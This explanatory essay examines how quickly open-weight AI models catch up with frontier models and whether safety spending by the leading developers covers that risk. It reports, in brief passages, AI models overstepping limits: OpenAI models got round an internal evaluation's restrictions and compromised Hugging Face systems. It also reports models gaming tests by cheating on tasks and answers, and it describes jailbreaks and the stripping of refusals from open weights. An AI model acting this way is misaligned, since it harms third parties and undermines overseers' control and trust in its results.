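# The spread of AI capability to many developers and the concentration of safety investment in a few

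## What does the argument claim?

A few well-funded companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models and do much of the published research on keeping such models safe. Other developers reach similar capabilities within months. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a language model that anyone can download and run, on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.ai published no safety framework explaining how it would find and control severe risks from the model.

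Cases like this one have prompted a worry that total safety effort could fall short of total risk, even if the leading companies' safety budgets grow in step with their own models. Some of the risk comes from developers whom those budgets do not reach.

### Leaders, followers and open weights

A leader is a developer whose models are at or near the highest measured capability at a given time. OpenAI and Anthropic are the usual examples in 2026. A follower is a developer that reaches a capability after a leader has shown it. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the first developer that has it to other developers and users. The lag is the time between when the first model reaches a given level of capability and when the first model from another specified group does.

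A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, where the developer also releases the training data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights matter most for risk because a user who has them can adapt the model to new purposes without rebuilding it. A licence may forbid some of those purposes, but developers often cannot enforce it. Closed models such as Claude stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests to them.

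A developer can be a follower without releasing its weights, and a leader can release some of its own, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with a model called gpt-oss.

### Why a release cannot be undone

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, block dangerous ones with classifiers (programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden), ban users and, if need be, withdraw the model. All of this requires control over access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are out, because people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does travel with the weights, but whoever holds the weights can often reverse it easily. Users do so as a matter of routine.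 Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals stripped out have appeared since its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

Closed models can also be jailbroken. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can repair the copy that everyone uses. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a repaired open-weight model helps only where downstream developers choose to install it. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do most of its safety work before release, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes.

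Nobody can eliminate the copies of the model's weights, but the harm that people can do with them may shrink over the years if defenders repair the weaknesses that the model can exploit. Access to the weights also has benefits, including private hosting and some kinds of safety research that require them.

### Misuse and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from over 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, such as those on jobs. The argument about diffusion concerns two kinds of severe harm, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with a model's help, for example by having it write the code for an attack on a power grid. Loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues class as a malfunction, is harm from an AI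 system that acts against the intentions of the people running it.

An incident from July 2026 shows the second mechanism on a small scale. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI's models got round the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the models to do this. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

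Safety spending by leading companies affects misuse and loss of control differently. An attacker can choose whichever sufficiently capable model has the weakest safeguards, so a single permissive release may be enough for an attack, however much other developers have spent. Loss of control depends more on how capable a system is, what its operators give it access to and how closely they monitor it. It can happen inside a leading company before anyone outside has the model, and in that case the company's own safety spending is needed. Diffusion also adds to this risk because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it. Still, the argument fits misuse better, and someone who thinks loss of control at the frontier far outweighs every other risk has good reason to resist it.

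### The premises

1. Capability reaches many developers soon after the leaders have it.
2. Safety investment, meaning the money, staff time and computing power that go into making AI systems less likely to cause severe harm, stays largely with the leaders.
3. The leaders' safety work protects other developers' models only in part.
4. A capability is still dangerous by the time it has spread.

Therefore total risk can grow faster than total safety effort reduces it, even if each leader's budget keeps pace with its own models.

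In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues come closest to this conclusion. They warn that the safety efforts of individual developers "may prove insufficient against the global landscape of AI development". They attribute this to the lack of common standards and of any means to verify what companies do, and make no claim about budgets. The Next Web quotes a shorter version from Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". More people defend the separate premises than the whole argument.

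The argument claims that AI capabilities soon spread from leading developers to others, and Anthropic, itself a leading developer, holds this view. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic expected other models to acquire Claude Mythos Preview's ability to build complete software exploits. They report that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had strong abilities of that kind within five months. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) attributes such spread to better training methods, which reduce the computing power needed to reproduce a given capability and so let more actors reproduce it. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking. In a broader comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that the open-weight Kimi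 K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in December.

The premise would be weaker if followers fell further behind leaders, or if they matched leaders on familiar tests but failed at unfamiliar or longer work. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in hacking ability. The finding on GLM-5.3 suggests that at least one open-weight model has made much of that gain.

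**Safety investment stays with the leaders.** Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI postponed the launch and trained test copies to perform malicious tasks, to see how harmful they could become. Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with open-weight models of similar capability but presented no comparable evaluations. They add that both companies may have judged their releases safe. The lack of published evaluations is also weak evidence of how much either company spent on testing.

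The premise would fail if followers began to invest seriously in safety as they neared the frontier, or if outsiders such as government institutes and nonprofits filled the gap. There are signs that followers are starting to invest more. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for such a delay. The following month Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, judged that the model had been released without meaningful safeguards. If they are right, Z.ai changed its practice but the model it released was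 not much safer as a result.

**Protection carries over only in part.** The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* ("P(doom)" means the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that safety research ends up doing harm because cautious laboratories adopt the safeguards it recommends and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. The diffusion argument is less drastic. It requires only that adoption be uneven, not that caution make a laboratory fall behind, which the post calls perhaps its weakest premise.

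The post also acknowledges that even the worst laboratories might adopt enough outside safety research to end up better than the median laboratory would have been without it. Its premise would be doubtful if followers' models turned out markedly safer because of methods that leaders had published. In tests described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, but some closed models, including one of Google's, cheated on their tasks about as readily as any, so the safety divide does not fall neatly between open and closed models.

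A leader's spending can also reduce risk elsewhere without changing a follower's model. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 cannot exploit the vulnerabilities they fixed. So even if the third premise is entirely true, the leaders' spending could still protect everybody, and the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise.

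**The danger continues after the lag ends.** AISI says defenders with access to the best closed models can use the lag to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards, but it calls this window short. Papadatos gives a reason to think it is too short, which is that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagrees and expects that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports a related argument for open models, that bad actors will get them regardless and good people can use them for protection. Companies including Microsoft and Nvidia have endorsed this argument in an open letter.

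Evidence that defenders regularly fix security flaws before open-weight models can exploit them would refute the premise, at least for hacking. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but cautioned that this didn't prove the models were safe. It is still some evidence of safety, though it concerns weaker models than those of late 2026.

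Many of these sources have a stake in the answer. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals, many of them open-weight. Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on. AISI doesn't sell models, so its measurements deserve more weight here than either camp's warnings or assurances.

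### From the premises to the conclusion

The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. If capability does not spread, the leaders' safety budgets cover nearly all the dangerous models. If followers also invest in safety, or the leaders' work fully protects followers' models, no large share of dangerous models is left uncovered. If a capability is harmless by the time it spreads, the lack of coverage does not matter.

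The four premises show only that the leaders' safety spending leaves some risk unaddressed. The conclusion also requires that risk to grow. This can happen even if followers stay a constant time behind the leaders, because their capabilities then rise as fast as the leaders' did some months earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders' models carry 10 units of risk after all safety work, the followers' models carry 5, and each year's progress would double both figures without further safety work. If the leaders do enough further work to hold their risk at 10 and the followers do none, the followers' risk reaches 20 after two years. Total risk has then doubled from 15 to 30, even though the leaders' safety work kept pace with progress. The followers' 20 units are the residual risk, which would remain even if the leaders' own risk were zero. Different numbers would give a different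 result, which is why the conclusion is worded with "can".

A developer can add to the total risk even if it reasons sensibly about its own model. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. On one test of practical biological knowledge, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well as gpt-oss. By that comparison, the release added little risk. But each release also raises the baseline for the next developer's comparison, so many small increases can add up to a large one.

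### Three claims about safety spending

The argument claims that because safety spending is unevenly spread across AI developers, more spending by those that already spend the most is ineffective at holding down total risk. People who worry about safety spending often confuse this with two other claims, that the world spends too little on AI safety in total and that the spending is unevenly spread. Hedlin (2026) comes close to the second of these in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, where he complains that the policy debate neglects open-weight models and asks the United States to make safer ones a national priority.

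Each of these claims can be true without the others. Total spending could be far too low even if every extra dollar spent by a leader protected the whole world because its methods spread freely. The remedy would then be more money, and it would hardly matter who spent it. Spending could be very uneven and still well placed if nearly all the danger arose at the frontier. And a very large total could still fail if it all went to models that attackers didn't need to use. "Ineffective" here means that the leaders' spending could not stop total risk from rising. In the invented example, that spending still prevented a great deal of harm, since without it the leaders' own risk would have gone from 10 to 40.

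Whether safety spending "matches" risk depends on the measure. If one leader spends $900 million a year on safety and its models carry 90 units of risk, while ten followers each spend $2 million and carry 3 units each, the leader outspends each follower 450 to 1. Per unit of risk, the ratio is only 15 to 1, or $10 million against about $0.67 million. The followers look underfunded by both measures, but the thesis depends on how much risk each extra dollar would remove, which neither measure shows. If a follower has never done basic testing, its next $10 million might remove a whole unit of risk, while the leader's next $10 million removes a tenth of one. But if the follower then publishes its weights and users strip out the safeguards, the same $10 million might remove almost nothing, and the money would do more good at the leader or in repairing the software that attackers target.

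## How long before other developers match the leaders?

Published estimates put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide because researchers test different skills and measure the lag in different ways.

### How researchers measure a lag

Researchers measure a lag by putting all the models on one scale and finding when a leading model first reached the follower's score. Building the scale is the harder step, because tests differ in difficulty and few evaluators run every model on every test. A model that gets 60% on a hard test may be more capable than one that gets 90% on an easy test, so raw percentages can mislead.

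CAISI handles this with item response theory, a method that came out of human exams. It assumes that each model has a capability θ, that each task has a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

When a model's capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model solves the task half the time. CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. Its overall scale is based on 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and a 400-point rise multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time.

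Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch calculates one score for each AI model by fitting a statistical model to results from many benchmarks. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores 158. Two models with the same score can have different strengths.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. Its ECI score is 151.6. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day of its release. By 28 May it was more than six months behind, only because time had passed. The average lag over every day of the year is therefore longer than the lag measured on release dates. The scores also have margins of error. The range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes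 the score of GPT-5.5, released three days later.

### Estimates of overall capability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best score of any model. From January 2023 to October 2025 the lag averaged 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which Epoch gave as "around 3 months" in its headline. Over the same period, the best open-weight model scored an average of 7 points below the best model overall.

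Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so Epoch treated it as having matched GPT-4 after about 14 months. The gap also varied widely around the average. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time, and there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

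Epoch AI's next estimate, in May 2026, used a different method and found that open-weight models lagged the best models by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To test significance, it randomly resampled the benchmark data many times and recalculated the scores. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch counted the two as level.

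That rule is generous because a model that loses 19 of 20 comparisons still counts as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), and Epoch calculates elsewhere that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point rise takes nearly seven months. Six or seven months is probably a better reading of Epoch's data than four.

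The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind, because the method changed between the two estimates and four months is well within the earlier interval. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was level with a six-month-old GPT-5.2 fits the stricter version of Epoch's estimate. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December is much shorter.

### Estimates for hacking

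Average capability matters less to the argument than capability at dangerous tasks, and several groups have measured the lag in hacking separately.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web attacks and cryptography. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technically minded novice, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years' and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

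The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and a successful attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

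These two results for GLM-5.2 give AISI's range of four to seven months. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated network, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not itself at the frontier of hacking.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The decrease since then is larger than any difference between Epoch's two estimates, and AISI used the same 70 tasks so that it could compare the results over time. But the recent figure is based on two models, and the earlier one comes from internal tests.

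CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months. One of its tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The test scores models on 16 milestones, from crashing the program, through reading and altering its memory, to running any code the attacker likes. CAISI reports that, across all 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the milestones, Claude Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%.

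In July 2026 the two institutes tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, only a month older, and step 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 reached 32% of the milestones. It never ran code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best models did so on about 20.

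Averages can mislead here, however, because an attacker who can try ten times may need only one success. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Nine failures against a real company would risk discovery, but the Last Ones simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Estimates of the lag differ more for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which followed in August. In Z.ai's own results, reported by Axios, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean no lag on that test. On ExploitBench, Z.ai placed it behind both.

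Anthropic also ran ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview, which was about four months older, did so in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance. On a private Anthropic test of taking control of programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks, and GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded at none.

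Epoch's October estimate of the lag is the longest for GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed the model on a version of the ECI for hacking and found that it scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. This estimate deserves more weight than the other two because Z.ai and Anthropic both have a reason to prefer a short lag. Z.ai gains customers if GLM-5.3 looks strong, and Anthropic gains support for restrictions on its rivals if the model looks dangerous. The model's scores are also in some doubt. The security company Irregular found that it had cheated to reach some of its answers, though it also succeeded at attacks with several stages (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

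| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall capability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
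| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

**Public tests understate how far followers lag.** Once a test's questions are public, a developer can train on them, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting a model until its score goes up. One tally of 17 benchmarks shows how much this may matter. It measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score on a test to when an open-weight model did. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 passed several scores 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview passed them in September 2024. By 2026 the lag was four to six months on the nine public tests and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

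CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 have the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it no more than two months behind, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

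Some of the difference has causes other than training on the answers. On a public set of mathematics problems from a student competition at Princeton, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.4%, so the test is too easy to show which model is better. The private tests in the tally also lean towards abstract reasoning, where followers may really be weaker. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. An estimate of eight to ten months may therefore be too long, though four to six is probably too short.

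The tally and AISI's findings also differ on the trend. In the tally, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank. Both can be right if followers have concentrated on this skill, and Axios reports that Chinese developers have been tuning their open-weight models for hacking.

Leading companies don't always release their best models, and Epoch can only score models that have enough public results, so the published lag can understate the real one. For example, if a leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower matches it four months after the release, the published lag is four months but the real lag is seven.

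**Evaluators may not draw out everything a model can do.** Unlike the previous error, this one makes models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up to GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker with the weights and enough time might get more out of either model.

CAISI tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off to see their full ability, but the public can't use them in that state. For a hacker whom the safeguards would stop, GLM-5.2 may have been the most useful model available in June 2026, even though it was four months behind.

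**Different skills spread at different speeds.** An average over mathematics, science and programming can hide a short lag in one dangerous skill or a long one in another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of visual reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results. None of these estimates covers the skills needed to make a biological weapon, so the lag there is largely a guess.

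The evidence suggests that the best open-weight models lag the leading models by roughly half a year, both overall and in hacking. The lag could plausibly be as short as four months for some hacking skills and as long as ten months for unfamiliar problems.

### How many developers are close behind?

Some followers also keep their weights private, so whether a model is closed is a poor guide to how far behind its developer is. Meta, which used to release its best models openly, released the closed Muse Spark in April 2026. Its ECI score of 155.1 was just below those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had appeared two months earlier. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, from about the same time, scored 149.1, a level that GPT-5 had passed almost eight months before. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, overtook Qwen 3.6 Plus within three weeks.

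OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in Epoch's table of May 2026. By a rough count, at least five developers had a model within 8 points (the average gap between open and closed models) of that score: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. Alibaba and Z.ai were within 10 points, which makes at least seven developers, four American and three Chinese.

DeepSeek probably belongs on the list as well. Its V4-Pro had no ECI score at the time, but it scored within about two percentage points of GLM-5.2 on every programming, science and mathematics test that CAISI reports. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which is less than 6 ECI points behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

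Seven or eight companies are few enough that a government or an industry body could in principle deal with each of them. But that count includes only the companies that can build such a model. Anyone can download Kimi K2.6 and use it if they can afford to run it.

### What does it cost to run a model that has caught up?

The open-weight models that AISI tested were cheaper than the closed models they matched. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

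Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens of new input, $0.26 for input already processed and $4.40 for output, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. AISI's $46 for 100 million tokens averages $0.46 per million. That is less than the price of new input, probably because most of the tokens in a long attack are earlier material that the model rereads at each step, charged at the lowest rate.

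Low prices partly make up for a model's lag behind the frontier. For the price of one run with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 71 runs with V4-Pro. That helps only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro got less far on the simulated network than frontier models of the same age. But with a model like Kimi K3, which succeeds occasionally, an attacker can partly make up for its unreliability by paying for more runs. Kumari describes how Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws. It combined them into a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention.

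These prices are for models that run in data centres. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented Nvidia chips of a kind that few people have at home. Renting such chips means dealing with a company that could, at least in principle, notice what the user is doing, which someone with a suitable machine at home can avoid.

The best estimate for home machines is still Epoch's from August 2025, which found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year or less. Epoch's list of its work on open models had no newer figure by late November 2026. If the estimate still holds and applies to hacking, a good gaming computer should be able to run a model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, by about February 2027. Both assumptions are uncertain, because Epoch measured general performance rather than hacking, and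 leading models have changed a great deal since then.

### Why can the gap grow if the lag stays the same?

If the leaders improve at a steady rate, the gap in capability is that rate multiplied by the lag in time. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year.

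Followers who lag the leaders by six months are 3 points behind when the leaders gain 6 points a year, and 7 points behind when the leaders gain 14. If progress doubled again to 28 points a year, the gap would be 14 points, even though the lag would still be six months. To keep the gap at 3 points when the leaders gain 14 a year, followers would have to cut their lag to about two and a half months.

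If the lag in months stays the same, the gap in points grows only while progress is speeding up. Epoch describes the rise since September 2024 as linear, and at a steady 14 points a year, a six-month lag always equals a gap of 7 points. Epoch's two estimates of the gap, 7 points and then 8, are consistent with little or no growth.

A lag that stays constant in months can grow when measured in other units. Suppose the length of the longest task that the best model can complete doubles every six months, and followers are six months behind. When the leaders can manage two-hour tasks, followers can manage one-hour tasks. Two years later, the limits are 32 hours and 16 hours. The ratio is still two to one, but the difference has grown from one hour to 16.

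How soon a particular danger spreads depends on how many months followers are behind the leaders, not how many points. If a model becomes dangerous at an ECI score of 170 and a leader gets there in January, a follower six months behind gets there in July, whether it was 3 points behind in January or 14. But a wider gap in points does give defenders who can use the leaders' models tools that are further ahead of what an attacker can download. Faster progress also brings the next danger sooner. If another one begins at 184 points, followers reach it a year after the first at 14 points of progress a year, and six months after at 28.

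## What lets followers catch up, and what could slow them?

Followers stay roughly half a year behind the leaders even though they have far less to spend. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. More computing power generally makes a better model, but falling costs, copied methods, distillation and released weights all shorten the followers' lag, and theft could remove it altogether. Expensive training runs, chip shortages and deliberate restrictions slow followers down.

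### Falling training costs

Training a model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year, because chips perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe both changes with one function. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware turns the money into f_h(i) operations, and the training algorithm turns those operations into performance p:

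p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

As compute efficiency (the combined function f_c) rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. This is called the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which helps the richest developers as much as anyone. This is called the performance effect. If only a company with $1 billion can reach some capability today, a medium-sized company will be able to reach it later and an individual later still, but by then the rich company will have a better one. A capability can therefore spread widely without anyone overtaking the leaders, and the leaders will usually be the first to reach new dangerous capabilities.

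The model has exceptions. If performance has a ceiling, extra efficiency doesn't help the leaders once they reach it, and everyone else catches up. This happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Some specialised models also need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the operations that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and his colleagues think similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon, and a small laboratory could build such a tool before any leader did.

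The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. In 2022, Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, which would be a fall of a little over threefold a year.

The rate is much less certain for current language models. Estimates that cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, are about threefold a year. These are probably too low because they leave out distillation and later training. Estimates based on the cost of reaching a given benchmark score reach 16-fold a year or more, but these are probably too high, partly because developers can tune a cheap model to a benchmark.

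The difference matters a great deal. If a follower has 1/R of the leader's budget and costs fall by a factor of g each year, the follower can afford the leader's capability after

L = ln R / ln g years.

This assumes that both have the same methods and that the follower's budget stays the same. For a capability that costs $1 billion to train today:

| Annual fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | When a developer with $100 million can afford it |
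|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $333 million | $111 million | 25 months |
| 6-fold | $167 million | $28 million | 15 months |
| 16-fold | $63 million | $4 million | 10 months |

Even at the fastest of these rates, followers would need more than six months to close a tenfold gap. To close it in six months, costs would have to fall a hundredfold a year. So either followers have other help or the gap is smaller than tenfold. It may well be smaller, because the tenfold figure covers all of a company's computing, including experiments and serving customers, and a leader may put only a modest share into any one model. But DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

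### Published methods and moving staff

A follower can copy a method that a leader has already paid to discover. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, though they knew only the outline of its design. Their program scored 80.3% on a standard test, compared with 90.2% for the original, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the compute. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models, several companies built their own within months.

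Leading developers have become more secretive in response to competition. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and his colleagues wrote at the time that efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. A follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what the leaders have learned. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights and methods, and can outbid followers for staff. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at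 OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

### Distillation

Distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one, helps followers more than leaders. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, such as programming problems, throws out the bad replies, and trains its own model to produce the rest. In its original, stricter sense, distillation means training on the probabilities that the stronger model gives to every possible next token, which outsiders usually can't see. Leaders routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a rival's model against the rival's terms of service is controversial.

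The leading American companies made several such allegations in 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February, alleging that Chinese companies were using intermediaries to get around its access restrictions. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in particular of free-riding. Eleven days later, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

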